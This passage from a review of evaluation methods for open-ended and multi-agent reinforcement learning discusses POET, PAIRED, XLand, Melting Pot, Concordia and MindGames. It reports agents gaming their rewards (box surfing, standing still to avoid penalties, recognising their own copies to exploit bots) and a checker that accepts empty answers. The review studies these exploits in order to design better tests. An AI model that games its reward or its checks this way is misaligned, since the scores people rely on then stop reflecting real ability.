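The amount of training mattered too. The standard run took about 132 million games and 34 hours to reach the ramp defence, while runs that learned from much smaller batches of games never reached it. Even in a successful run, box surfing first appeared roughly 270 million games after the ramp defence. A designer who stopped training in between would have thought that the agents had no new strategies left to find and that the simulator had no flaws for them to exploit.

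### Testing the agents outside the game

The reward couldn't show whether the agents were improving, because every point the hiders gained was a point the seekers lost. A steady reward could mean that both teams were getting better or that neither was. Elo or TrueSkill ratings would show whether new versions beat earlier ones, but not whether they had learned a new skill or improved at an old one.

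Baker and colleagues therefore trained their hide-and-seek agents further on five tests with the same kinds of objects. They compared them with agents that had no previous training and agents that had learned to explore by earning rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| test | result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| count boxes that have moved out of sight | slightly worse than the explorers |
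| lock a box and return to the start | slightly better than both |
| find the right order for locking four boxes | slightly better than both |
| put boxes on marked spots | slightly better than both |
| build a shelter around a cylinder | same final score as untrained agents, reached slightly more slowly |

Agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than agents from the first at returning to their starting point. But on the two building tests, agents that had not yet learned to use any tools did about as well as later ones. The shelter result is the most surprising, since the agents had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters.

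Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to be reused elsewhere. Whatever the cause, the agents' increasingly clever strategies in one game were poor evidence of a general ability to build things.

### POET and the walkers that stood still

In hide-and-seek, the agents made the game harder for each other, but the arena's random layouts didn't depend on how well they played. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) uses a program that creates harder tasks as agents improve. Its agents are simulated two-legged walkers, and its tasks are obstacle courses with gaps, stumps, steps and rough ground. A walker earns points for moving forward and loses small amounts for tilting and effort. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the run ends. To solve a course, it has to reach the end with at least 230 points.

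Walkers that trained only on a hard course learned to walk to a difficult obstacle and stand still until time ran out. This degenerate strategy avoided the penalty for falling. One walker lowered a foot into a wide gap and balanced there. The best scores from five attempts at each of three courses were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6.

A beginner can score more by standing still. Suppose a walker has 20 points when it reaches a gap, would finish with 230 if it crossed, and would lose 100 if it fell. If it crosses with probability p, the average gain from trying is 210p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 100/310, or about 32%. Below that, the walker scores more by stopping, but once it stops trying, it can't improve.

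POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker. It then repeats three steps:

1. Once a course's walker scores at least 200, POET can make randomly altered copies of the course. It keeps a copy only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which excludes courses that are too hard or too easy, and it gives priority to unfamiliar ones.
2. Each walker trains on its own course.
3. From time to time, POET tries the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, it takes over.

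POET keeps up to 20 courses at once and drops the oldest to make room for new ones. In each full run, it tried to replace a walker about 19,000 times, and about half of those attempts succeeded.

The transfers helped even on easy courses. On flat ground, one walker learned to shuffle along on its knees. POET transferred a copy of that walker to a course with small stumps, where it kept tripping and eventually learned to stand. POET then moved it back to the flat course, where it reached 349 points. The kneeling walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training. Without transfers, POET solved none of the courses in the hardest group.

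Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler method that started with flat ground and gradually made the course more like a chosen target. They gave it as much computing as POET had used to reach that target. It often solved the easiest group of targets but not the harder ones. The comparison favours POET because all the targets were courses that POET had already created and solved. POET might never explore courses like one designed by someone else, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee reaching a particular target.

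### Regret and impossible tasks

POET needs someone to choose its limits of 50 and 300, and suitable limits for another environment would be different. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, propose a method called PAIRED that has no such limits. One program designs mazes for two agents. The protagonist is the agent that the researchers want to train, and the antagonist is an ally of the designer. For a maze θ, the designer's reward is

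regret = U(antagonist on θ) − U(protagonist on θ)

where U is an agent's score, with later rewards counting for less. The designer and the antagonist learn to increase regret, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

An older method, minimax training, has no antagonist and simply rewards the designer when the protagonist does badly. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point, minus a deduction for the time taken:

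| maze | antagonist | protagonist | regret | minimax designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| a little too hard for the protagonist | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| much longer | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| no path to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A minimax designer maximizes its reward by walling off the goal, but PAIRED's designer gets no reward for that because both agents fail. PAIRED's designer gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns that maze, the designer has to find a harder one.

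Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed. PAIRED's agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained with minimax solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. In a separate experiment with a simulated hopping robot, a minimax opponent that could push on the robot's joints made the task impossible and kept the robot's reward at zero for the rest of training.

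Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three programs reach an equilibrium in which the designer and antagonist jointly play a best response, the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Training may not reach that equilibrium, and the antagonist only approximates a perfect player. If both agents fail a difficult but solvable maze, the measured regret is zero, so the designer is not rewarded for proposing it. Zero regret can therefore mean that a task is impossible, that it is too easy, or that neither agent is good enough yet.

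The designer program is also hard to train. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, note that the strongest earlier results came from generating mazes at random and keeping those with high estimated regret. Their method, ACCEL, makes small changes to such mazes.

### Learnability

Computing true regret requires the best possible score on every task, which is rarely known, so methods without an antagonist have to estimate it. One common estimate, MaxMC, is the agent's best score so far on a level minus the score its own network predicts, averaged over the run. Another, positive value loss, averages how far results exceed those predictions.

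A poor prediction can make a mastered level look useful. If an agent always scores 1 but its network predicts 0.6 because it can see only part of the map, MaxMC estimates a regret of 0.4 even though the true regret is zero.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked these estimates against learnability on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task. A level's learnability is p(1 − p), where p is how often the agent succeeds. It is zero for levels the agent always or never solves, and highest, at 0.25, for levels it solves half the time. The formula is meant to combine the chance of a successful run to learn from, p, with the room left for improvement, 1 − p.

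MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that mastered levels often ranked as highly as useful ones. Agents therefore spent much of their training on levels they could already solve.

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative tests the current agent on, for example, 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains it on a mixture of those and new random levels. In four sets of tasks, its agents did better on their worst levels than agents from the regret-based methods.

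This is evidence against the estimates of regret more than against regret itself. In the single-robot task, Rutherford and colleagues closely approximated true regret by using only solvable levels and scoring each as 1 − p. Training on this score did about as well as training on learnability. The same formula did badly when unsolvable levels were included, because it gives them the highest score.

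Later work has taken both approaches. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability to choose levels. *TRACED* (2025) tries to correct the regret estimate by adding the agent's errors in predicting what will happen next. It also uses a measure of how much training on one task helps with others, and reports that both additions improved training.

Learnability can also fail, by giving a high score to a level where there is nothing to learn. Suppose a level hides the goal behind one of two identical doors and ends after one guess. Every agent succeeds half the time, so the level always gets the maximum score of 0.25. Rutherford and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only tasks without randomness, where each run either succeeds or fails.

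Their way of testing agents may be more useful to an evaluator than their way of training them. They generate 10,000 random levels, make sure each is solvable, and run the agent ten times on each. Then they select the levels where the agent did worst, such as the bottom 1%, run it on those again, and report only the new results. In the single-robot task, every method had a similar average over all levels, and the methods differed only on the worst ones.

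The second set of runs is necessary because the agent will do badly on some levels by chance. If it had exactly a 50% chance of success on every level, it would succeed two times or fewer in ten tries on about 550 of the 10,000 levels. Without new runs, those levels would wrongly look like serious weaknesses.

### XLand's games

The mazes and obstacle courses above vary the terrain but keep the same goal. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) presents XLand, a DeepMind system that varies the goals as well. A task consists of a three-dimensional world, a goal for each player, and the other players.

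XLand builds goals from simple conditions, such as holding a yellow sphere, standing on a red floor or seeing an opponent. A goal can combine several conditions and offer alternatives, and a player earns 1 point for every time step in which its goal is met. In hide-and-seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent and the other's is not to be seen. With about 200 basic conditions, the system can produce more than 10^37 different two-player games.

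Stooke and colleagues used several measures to make sure their test games were varied. Two of them are calculated over every combination of true and false conditions in which at least one player scores. Competitiveness is the share of these in which some players score and others don't, and cooperativeness is the share in which everyone scores. Balance is the highest cooperativeness a game can reach when the colours in its goals are swapped in any consistent way. If some swap gives both players the same goal, the game is perfectly balanced, since colour shouldn't affect difficulty. A version of capture the flag has a balance of 1, and hide-and-seek has a balance of 1/3. A well-balanced game can still have a dominant strategy, as Workshop Warfare does.

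XLand also includes a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres. A player scores while holding a sphere unless the opponent holds the same colour or the one that counters it. Purple counters yellow, black counters purple, and yellow counters black.

In one test, the opponent always went for the yellow sphere, so the natural counter was purple. An earlier agent picked a sphere more or less at random, while the final agent noticed what the opponent was holding and stole it. Stealing was a reasonable way to score, but it meant the cycle in the rules didn't test whether the agent could choose the right counter. Giving each player a set of spheres that the other can't touch would test that more directly.

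An earlier agent found a similar shortcut in a task about keeping a ball from rolling to the bottom of a slope. Agents scored whenever the ball was neither on the bottom floor nor in their hands. The earlier agent kept lifting the ball and dropping it, scoring during each fall. The final agent threw the ball up the slope and blocked it with its body.

### Choosing XLand's tasks and scoring them

Most of XLand's possible tasks are too easy or too hard for a given agent, so the system filters them during training. It runs the agent and a control that acts at random ten times each on every proposed task. The agent trains on the task only if the agent rarely gets a high score and reliably beats the control, and the control does badly. The limits for these conditions change during training. When Stooke and colleagues removed this filter, one of their main measures of performance fell by about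 65%.

"Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" divides an agent's score in each game by that of the best mixture of known agents, because some games offer far more points than others. It then sorts the results from worst to best and records the percentiles from 0 to 50 rather than the average, which can hide complete failures. One agent counts as better than another only if it does at least as well at every recorded percentile and better at one or more.

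Suppose a specialist scores 100% on four games out of ten and zero on the other six, while a generalist scores 35% on all ten. The specialist has the higher average, 40% to 35%. But its six zeros put it behind the generalist at every percentile from 0 to 50, so the method ranks the generalist higher. If the specialist scored 100% on six games instead, it would lead at the median but trail at the lowest percentiles, and the method wouldn't rank either above the other.

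The final agent scored 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median on a fixed test set of 11,746 tasks it hadn't trained on. A score above 100% means it did better than the best mixture used for comparison. It earned at least one point on 95% of the tasks.

Stooke and colleagues then examined the tasks on which the agent never scored. Some required it to make an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor, which the opponent could refuse to do. In another, a physics bug had put the object out of reach. The agent scored on every task that wasn't impossible, though scoring took only one successful time step out of 900. Examining the zero scores revealed broken tasks that an average would have hidden.

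### Tasks written by language models

XLand can combine its conditions in a huge number of ways, but it can't create a new kind of condition. A language model can write a new program with its own rules and scoring. *TRACE* (2026) gives a model a description of a skill, an account of what the agent currently does wrong, and examples of its failures. The model then writes a training environment for that skill. The environment has to generate scenarios from a random seed, list the legal actions, track invalid moves and award points.

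The prompt also asks for "shaped rewards", which give an agent partial credit. This helps beginners, but it can create degenerate strategies, such as walking up to an obstacle to collect the points and then stopping. A model that writes both the task and the scoring can easily miss such a flaw, because the same misunderstanding may affect both.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source language models, creates coding tasks from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to software projects. Fixed rules remove unsuitable pull requests, a language model scores the rest, and the system draws a sample balanced by subject and difficulty. An agent then rewrites each sampled pull request as a coding task and builds an environment in which a program can check the answer.

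The environment then has to pass two checks. The first is mechanical and tests that it works. In the second, another agent attempts the task, and a judge reviews the attempt and decides whether the task is worth training on. The aim is for a failed attempt to reflect the task's difficulty rather than a broken environment.

The checks catch different problems. An environment can run without errors and still accept an empty answer, as τ-bench did. A judge who sees the agent succeed without doing any work may notice this. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the task could be hard or impossible. Testing a known correct solution helps, because if it passes and the original code fails, the task is solvable and an agent can't pass by doing nothing.

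### Where variety doesn't help

Varying the tasks works well against strategies that depend on one layout, such as memorising the route through a maze, but it does nothing about a flaw that all the tasks share. Box surfing works in any arena with a ramp and a loose box, wherever the walls are. In Baker and colleagues' experiments, variety helped agents find the simulator flaw that makes box surfing possible. The strategy appeared only in the versions with random walls, because agents in the other versions never got far enough to discover it.

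The tasks can also be less varied than they look. A minimax designer can generate endless different mazes that all have a blocked goal. A language model can write a hundred games with different stories in which the same opening move always wins. Kumar and colleagues' Core War programs, all written by one model, came to behave more alike even though their code stayed varied. So the number of tasks and the variety of their descriptions are poor measures of how many different skills they require.

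A better check is to count the tasks that one simple strategy can solve. XLand already rejects tasks on which random actions do well, and a designer could extend that filter with other simple programs, such as one that stands still or repeats a known exploit. The designer could also train an exploiter across the whole set of tasks to look for simple strategies that nobody has thought of.

Choosing tasks that the agent does badly on can also teach it the wrong behavior. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) proves that this can happen when tasks depend on random factors the agent can't observe. Suppose a prize is behind the left door in 80% of rooms and the right door in the rest, and the agent can't tell which kind of room it is in. It should always go left, but a system that selects tasks the agent fails will then keep giving it rooms with the prize on the right. If the agent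 switches to the right door, its success rate in the original mix of rooms falls from 80% to 20%.

Changing the tasks makes scores harder to compare, just as changing the opponents does. *GlyphBench* (2026) limits the total score in each of its 303 standard tasks to between −1 and 1, so that a few tasks with large rewards can't outweigh the rest. This limit puts the scores on the same scale but doesn't make the tasks equally hard, so half a point may be easy to get in one task and nearly impossible in another.

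XLand divides an agent's score by the best known result, which adjusts for some of that difference in difficulty, but the best known result can change. An agent that scores 450 points gets 90% when the best mixture scores 500, and 50% once a better one scores 900, even though its play hasn't changed. During training, Stooke and colleagues updated these reference scores with each new generation of agents. For their published results, they used a fixed set of tasks and opponents.

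## Melting Pot and the Concordia Contest: testing with unfamiliar partners

An agent that has trained only with copies of itself may cooperate well with them and badly with anyone else. Varying the maps and goals won't reveal this if the co-players stay the same. Melting Pot, a suite of multiplayer games from DeepMind, therefore tests agents with held-out partners, meaning co-players they never met in training.

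### Residents and visitors

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) builds each test scenario from a "substrate", which is the base game with its map, objects and physics, and a "background population" of bots that play in it. Researchers can train their own agents, the "focal population", in the substrate for as long as they like, but these agents meet the background bots only in the test.

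In a resident scenario, the focal agents outnumber the bots, so the test shows whether their way of cooperating still works with a few strangers present. In a visitor scenario, the bots are the majority and the focal agents have to fit in with them. In both, the score is the average reward of the focal agents only.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. In one substrate, Clean Up, players earn points by eating apples, which grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns no points, so everyone would rather leave it to the others. The researchers made bots with particular characters by training them on simple behaviours and writing short scripts to switch between those behaviours. One Clean Up bot, for example, cleans only while other players are cleaning.

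### Why always cooperating and always defecting should both fail

Another substrate is a prisoner's dilemma for eight players, who walk around collecting resources that stand for cooperation or defection and then interact with someone nearby. A simplified version shows how the scenarios work. Suppose every pair meets ten times, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A "grim" bot cooperates until a player defects against it, and then always defects against that player. The table gives a focal agent's average points per meeting:

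| scenario | always cooperate | always defect | Tit for Tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| one visitor among seven bots that always cooperate | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| one visitor among seven grim bots | 3.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| seven residents and one bot that always cooperates | 3.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| seven residents and one bot that always defects | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| one visitor among seven bots that always defect | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

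Always defecting works well when visiting unconditional cooperators, but it provokes grim bots and ruins the residents' interactions with one another. Always cooperating fails among defectors. Tit for Tat does best on average, although it doesn't exploit the unconditional cooperators.

How badly a strategy fails depends on which scenarios the designers include. Melting Pot's 2023 contest gave entrants public scenarios like the first four in the table, but none like the last. Over the first four, always cooperating averages 2.89 points and Tit for Tat 2.93, so an agent loses almost nothing by ignoring what its partners do. MeltingTeam, one of the top six teams in the contest, trained its agents simply to cooperate in this game because that generally scored better than always defecting.

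Agapiou and colleagues trained some agents on individual rewards and others on the group's. The selfish agents did better on average, but in Clean Up only the group-minded agents learned to do significantly better than random play. Agapiou and colleagues conclude that an agent would need to switch between selfish and group-minded behavior to do well across the whole suite.

### What won the Melting Pot contest

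*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan et al., 2024) reports on a contest with more than 600 participants. Its four substrates were the prisoner's dilemma, Clean Up, a berry-growing game and Territory, in which players claim walls and can knock one another out. In the development phase, 73 teams submitted agents and tested them on 22 public scenarios. The organisers then ranked 23 teams on 51 held-out scenarios, and eight of them beat the best of DeepMind's earlier agents. For ten days, however, teams could see their scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and adjust their agents, so the test was not completely held out.

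The winning team, Marlshmallows, used no machine learning. It wrote a separate set of rules for each game, and some of the rules let its agents recognise one another. In Territory, every agent began by turning and firing its claiming beam in a fixed sequence. Agents treated any neighbour that did something else as a stranger and attacked it when they could. In Clean Up, the agents first lined up along the west wall. After 35 time steps, the two nearest the water started cleaning and the others went to eat apples. If the cleaners saw enough other players in the water, they also left for the apples and let cooperative bots do the cleaning.

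This resembles the Southampton team's trick of using opening moves as a password. Southampton had to enter 112 programs to get enough partners, whereas Melting Pot fills all the focal places from a single entry. At least two other leading teams looked for ways to tell their own agents from the bots.

Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high scores often left the background bots with low scores, and that the problem was worst for hand-written agents. Hand-written rules would have been a fair way to win if they had produced cooperation with strangers. In one video, two focal agents killed the only bot and then shared the territory. This strategy exploited the scoring, which ignored the bots' rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, defecting against a cooperator raises the focal agent's payoff from 3 to 5 and cuts the partner's from 3 to 0, so a score that counted both players'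 points would fall by 1 instead of rising by 2.

Averaging over the four games hid another weakness in the top two teams, which did very well in some games and badly in others. The winner's agents preferred the resource that stands for defection in the prisoner's dilemma, and a statistical analysis of eight entries rated the winner among the weakest at that game.

Trivedi and colleagues had expected that agents trained by reinforcement learning wouldn't exploit the difference between focal agents and bots, but hadn't allowed for people programming agents by hand to do so. In hindsight, they would have preferred to rank teams game by game and to use several measures of how well everyone did. They also suspected that the held-out scenarios were too similar to the public ones.

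Placing a single focal agent among unfamiliar agents would prevent it from recognising copies of itself, since none would be present, whereas ranking by game would not. Comparing its score there with its score in groups that include its copies would show how much an entry relies on them.

### The Concordia Contest

Many of the same organisers ran a successor for language-model agents at NeurIPS 2024. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report that 25 teams submitted final agents. In Concordia, a text simulation, agents describe what they want to do, and a language model acting as game master decides what happens. Every entry ran on Gemma 2, a small model with 9 billion parameters, so nobody could win by paying for a stronger model. The teams wrote only the code around it, such as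 prompts, memory and calculations.

There were five kinds of situation:

- friends choose which pub to meet in
- merchants haggle over fruit
- workers decide whether to strike
- village elders negotiate an alliance against raiders
- reality-show contestants talk and then play small games, including the prisoner's dilemma

The final test used 14 held-out scenarios that varied the time, place, partners and number of players. As in Melting Pot, the agents were sometimes residents and sometimes visitors. Most partners made cooperation worthwhile, but the organisers added some that didn't, to catch agents that cooperate with everyone.

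The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible score in each scenario, to 1, the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the "rational agent" baseline. Scores tended to be 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that needed persuasion, negotiation or coordination.

Several teams said their agents had scored much higher during development. Smith and colleagues suggest these agents may have overfitted to the public scenarios. Teams also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through, which could explain some of the drop. Running the final agents on both sets of scenarios with the same model would separate the two causes.

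The organisers then had the top five agents and the baseline play one another. The columns below give Elo ratings from separate sets of games, so only the order within each column matters:

| agent | approach | with preset partners | with other finalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| megamind | picks a personality to counter the other players | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | builds a model of the situation and the other players | 1577 | 1538 |
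| super_agent | reasons about others' thoughts and avoids risk | 1566 | 1476 |
| cgcal | looks for common ground while tracking its own profit | 1564 | 1561 |
| loss_aversion_agent | picks the action with the smallest expected loss | 1562 | 1533 |
| rational_agent | baseline | 1477 | 1459 |

The agent that had done best with the organisers' preset partners, megamind, came last among the finalists, below the baseline. The winner, cgcal, had placed fourth with those partners. Some of this may be chance, since megamind's earlier 24-point lead over cgcal corresponds to an expected score of only 53%, and other ranking methods put megamind fourth of the six in the final. But every method put cgcal first, so a contest that had stopped after the preset partners would probably have picked the wrong winner.

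No single style won. Three of the six agents that did best with preset partners were designed to avoid risks or losses, but another agent based on loss aversion came 18th out of 26, counting the baseline. Two entries tried to detect copies of themselves or likely colluders, a trick that had worked in Melting Pot, but they finished 20th and 23rd. According to the researchers' statistical model, the main difference between the best agents and the baseline was skill at persuasion.

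### Changing the rules in CoopEval

Melting Pot and Concordia change the partners, whereas *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the same six language models and changed the rules. The models played four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. One was a prisoner's dilemma in which each player scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 3 and the partner scores 0.

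In a single round, defecting is dominant. The researchers tried four kinds of change:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round. Against a grim partner, steady cooperation earns 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points on average. Always defecting earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average of 7.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent history. One version also shows the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
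- **Mediation.** Players can let a mediator move for them. The mediator might cooperate if everyone has delegated to it and defect otherwise.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on their moves. Suppose anyone who defects has to pay the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 2, and cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2 instead of 1. Cooperation is now strictly dominant.

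The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. In the results, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates:

| rules | average score | average after selection | best model in an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| single round | 0.07 | 0.02 | GPT-5.2 (0.14) |
| repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning (0.65) |
| reputation, partner's own history | 0.32 | not measured | Qwen3-30B (0.40) |
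| reputation, longer history | 0.23 | not measured | Qwen3-30B (0.32) |
| mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 | Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning (0.87) |
| contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning (1.14) |

(A model can score above 1 if it gets more than its share, for example through payments under a contract.)

Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had the highest average under repetition and contracts, and the lowest under both kinds of reputation. One possible reason is that the other companies' models often defected in the first round of two of the games, when nobody had a history yet, while the Gemini models were less inclined to. The exact order is uncertain because the researchers ran each combination of models only three times, and the margins of error for reputation were large.

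The "after selection" column comes from a simulation in which models that score well become more common. In the single-round games, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated about half the time. Under the other rules, selection favoured cooperation. It could also change the ranking: in a game about paying into a common pool, played with contracts, Qwen3-30B came second in an equal mix of models but second to last once selection had changed the mix.

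Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each kind of change. For repetition, and for reputation with the longer history, this requires a long enough expected game. Everyone defecting is still an equilibrium, so the proof doesn't predict what the models will do. In practice, the average ranged from 0.23 to 0.80. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts may be easier for a model to understand than a list of past moves, and cautions that the experiment compared only particular versions of these rules.

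The contracts are a mixed success for test designers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models' proposals made cooperation at least weakly dominant 81% of the time. Once such a contract is in force, choosing the final move takes hardly any strategic skill, so the game can only test whether an agent can draft a good contract and recognise one when voting.

### Choosing the mix of partners

Testing with held-out partners penalises agents that have memorised how particular opponents play. But an agent's score still depends on which partners it meets, as it did in Axelrod's tournaments, because somebody has to choose them. If most of those partners reward the same behaviour, an agent can score well without responding to what any of them do.

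Melting Pot's mining game makes this easy to calculate. As *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) explains, a player can mine iron alone for 1 point, while gold pays 8 points to each of two players who mine the same piece within three time steps. Suppose that trying for gold takes as long as mining two pieces of iron, and that some partners always help with gold and the rest never do. An agent that always tries for gold gets 8 points or nothing, and one that always mines iron gets 2. A perfectly adaptive agent recognises each partner at once and does whichever is better:

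| partners who help | always gold | always iron | perfect adaptation | best fixed strategy, as a share of perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.4 | 2 | 6.8 | 94% |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 5 | 80% |
| 25% | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 57% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 2 | 2.6 | 77% |

An agent that ignores its partner gets 94% of the perfect score when 80% of partners are helpful, so the test hardly measures adaptation. It gets only 57% when 25% are helpful. A designer can therefore choose a mix in which the best fixed strategy does as badly as possible. Reporting a separate score for each type of partner also helps, because it would reveal that an agent that always tries for gold scores zero with unhelpful partners.

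Some partners are so capable that the agent under test doesn't have to do anything to score well. In one of Melting Pot's cooking scenarios, an agent that took random actions scored higher than every trained agent because it stayed out of the competent bots' way. Trying simple programs, as with XLand's tasks, would reveal such scenarios before a contest starts.

Partners also stop being unfamiliar once they are public. In October 2026, researchers were still testing new agents in the mining game alongside Melting Pot's official cooperator, defector and mixed bots. Keeping the same co-players, like the frozen reference opponents in the *MINDGAMES* contest, makes results comparable across years, but it also gives developers time to learn how they behave. Organisers can keep some partners private and replace them after each contest, or use the other entries as partners, as Concordia did in its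 final round.

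## The MindGames competition and other text-game arenas

In Melting Pot, the organisers supplied the unfamiliar partners. In the MindGames competition at NeurIPS 2025, most opponents and teammates were other people's entries, so an agent that kept breaking the rules affected everyone's results.

The competition drew 944 agents from 76 teams, and *MINDGAMES* analyses 29,571 recorded games. They ran on the open-source platform that Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TextArena*. There were four games:

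- **Colonel Blotto.** Two players secretly divide 20 troops among three fields. Whoever sends more troops to a field wins it, and winning two fields wins the round. A game has nine rounds.
- **Three-player prisoner's dilemma.** In each of five rounds, the players chat and then choose, separately for each opponent, whether to cooperate or defect.
- **Codenames.** Two teams of two compete. A "spymaster" can see which words on a board belong to the team and gives one-word clues, and an "operative" guesses the words.
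- **Secret Mafia.** Two of the six players are secretly mafia. They choose a victim each night, and each day everyone discusses who the mafia are and votes somebody out.

Teams could enter an Efficient division, for open models with up to 9 billion parameters, or an Unlimited one. From July to October 2025 they played on an open ladder and could revise their agents at any time. For the final stage, the organisers froze the agents, reset all ratings and ran another 4,264 games.

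### Winning because others broke the rules

Language models often reply in the wrong format or try an illegal move. Each game dealt with this differently:

| game | after an invalid move | games with an error, open ladder | final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | one retry, then the player loses the game | 16.5% | 8.5% |
| prisoner's dilemma | the move becomes "cooperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Codenames | an illegal clue loses the game at once | 85.4% | 38.6% |
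| Secret Mafia | two invalid votes in a row eliminate the player; the game silently corrects mistakes by special roles | 77.9% | 50.3% |

The Secret Mafia winner in the Efficient division, from the team RLGaming, made errors in 4 of its 130 games. Other players made errors in 129 of them, and their fatal errors ended 61 of the games. Games cut short by errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual 8 to 12, which left little time for deception or detective work. The organisers conclude that an agent's rank mostly reflected how well it survived other agents' mistakes.

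The overall error rate of 50.3% understates the problem in the Efficient division, where each of the top five agents had only one error-free game. Only seven agents qualified in that division and each game needed six players, so the same unreliable agents kept appearing in games. One of them, from the team Order of the Phoenix, made errors in 111 of its 132 games.

Surviving doesn't explain the whole ranking, though. The third-placed agent, from the team Odyssean, made no errors and won 46% of its games, while RLGaming's won 73%. The careful agents may have differed in skill at persuasion, or partly in their luck in drawing roles, since agents won more often as mafia.

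*MINDGAMES* proposes two warning signs for other contests: an error rate above about 30%, and early-ending games whose median length is less than half the expected length. When both are present, the organisers recommend reading the ranking as a measure of robustness to other agents' failures, not of strategic skill. Secret Mafia clearly fails this test, and the organisers describe Codenames as a mixture of strategy and error avoidance.

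The published counts allow a rough check on Codenames. Only spymasters give clues, so only they can lose the game by giving an illegal one. When an agent is a spymaster, any other player's illegal clue comes from the opposing team and wins the agent the game. When the agent is an operative, an illegal clue is equally likely to come from its own teammate and lose it the game. If all the other spymasters are equally careless, about two-thirds of other players' illegal clues will help the agent and one-third will hurt it.

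Now suppose that agents have no skill beyond avoiding errors, so they win exactly half of their error-free games. These are the win rates that this would produce in the Efficient division, next to the real ones:

| team | games | illegal clues by the agent | by others | predicted win rate | actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In2AI | 69 | 4 | 34 | 55% | 57% |
| RLGaming | 69 | 6 | 36 | 54% | 58% |
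| Corleone | 45 | 4 | 19 | 53% | 51% |
| STARS | 69 | 17 | 24 | 43% | 41% |
| Odyssean | 44 | 12 | 16 | 42% | 41% |

The predictions are all within four points of the results. There were too few games to rule out moderate differences in skill, but the win rates don't clearly show any. A designer could also test a script that always gives the same harmless legal clue and waits for the other team to make a mistake. Such a script might have done very well on the open ladder, where illegal clues ended most games.

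Fatal errors seem much less common in Colonel Blotto, and they were rare among the top agents. The best three agents in the Efficient division made none in 446 games, and their opponents made only six. But Corleone's agent, which came fourth, won 73 of its 183 games (40%), and 71 of its games ended because the opponent made a fatal error, so it won only about two games by playing better. Reporting error rates for each pair of agents, rather than a single rate for the whole game, would reveal this problem.

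### What the prisoner's dilemma rewarded

The prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors because the environment treated every invalid move as cooperation. An agent that wrote only gibberish would therefore have always cooperated. The rule also made defection more profitable, since defecting against such an agent always earned 5 points instead of the 3 earned by cooperating.

The final reward ignored most of the points. The player with the highest total got +1 and the others got −1, but if several players tied for the highest total, each of them got +1. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for each pair of players, a five-round game could go like this:

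| how the three players behave | total points | rewards |
|---|---|---|
| all always cooperate | 30, 30, 30 | +1, +1, +1 |
| all always defect | 10, 10, 10 | +1, +1, +1 |
| one defects in the last round only, two always cooperate | 34, 27, 27 | +1, −1, −1 |
| one always defects, two play Tit for Tat | 18, 19, 19 | −1, +1, +1 |

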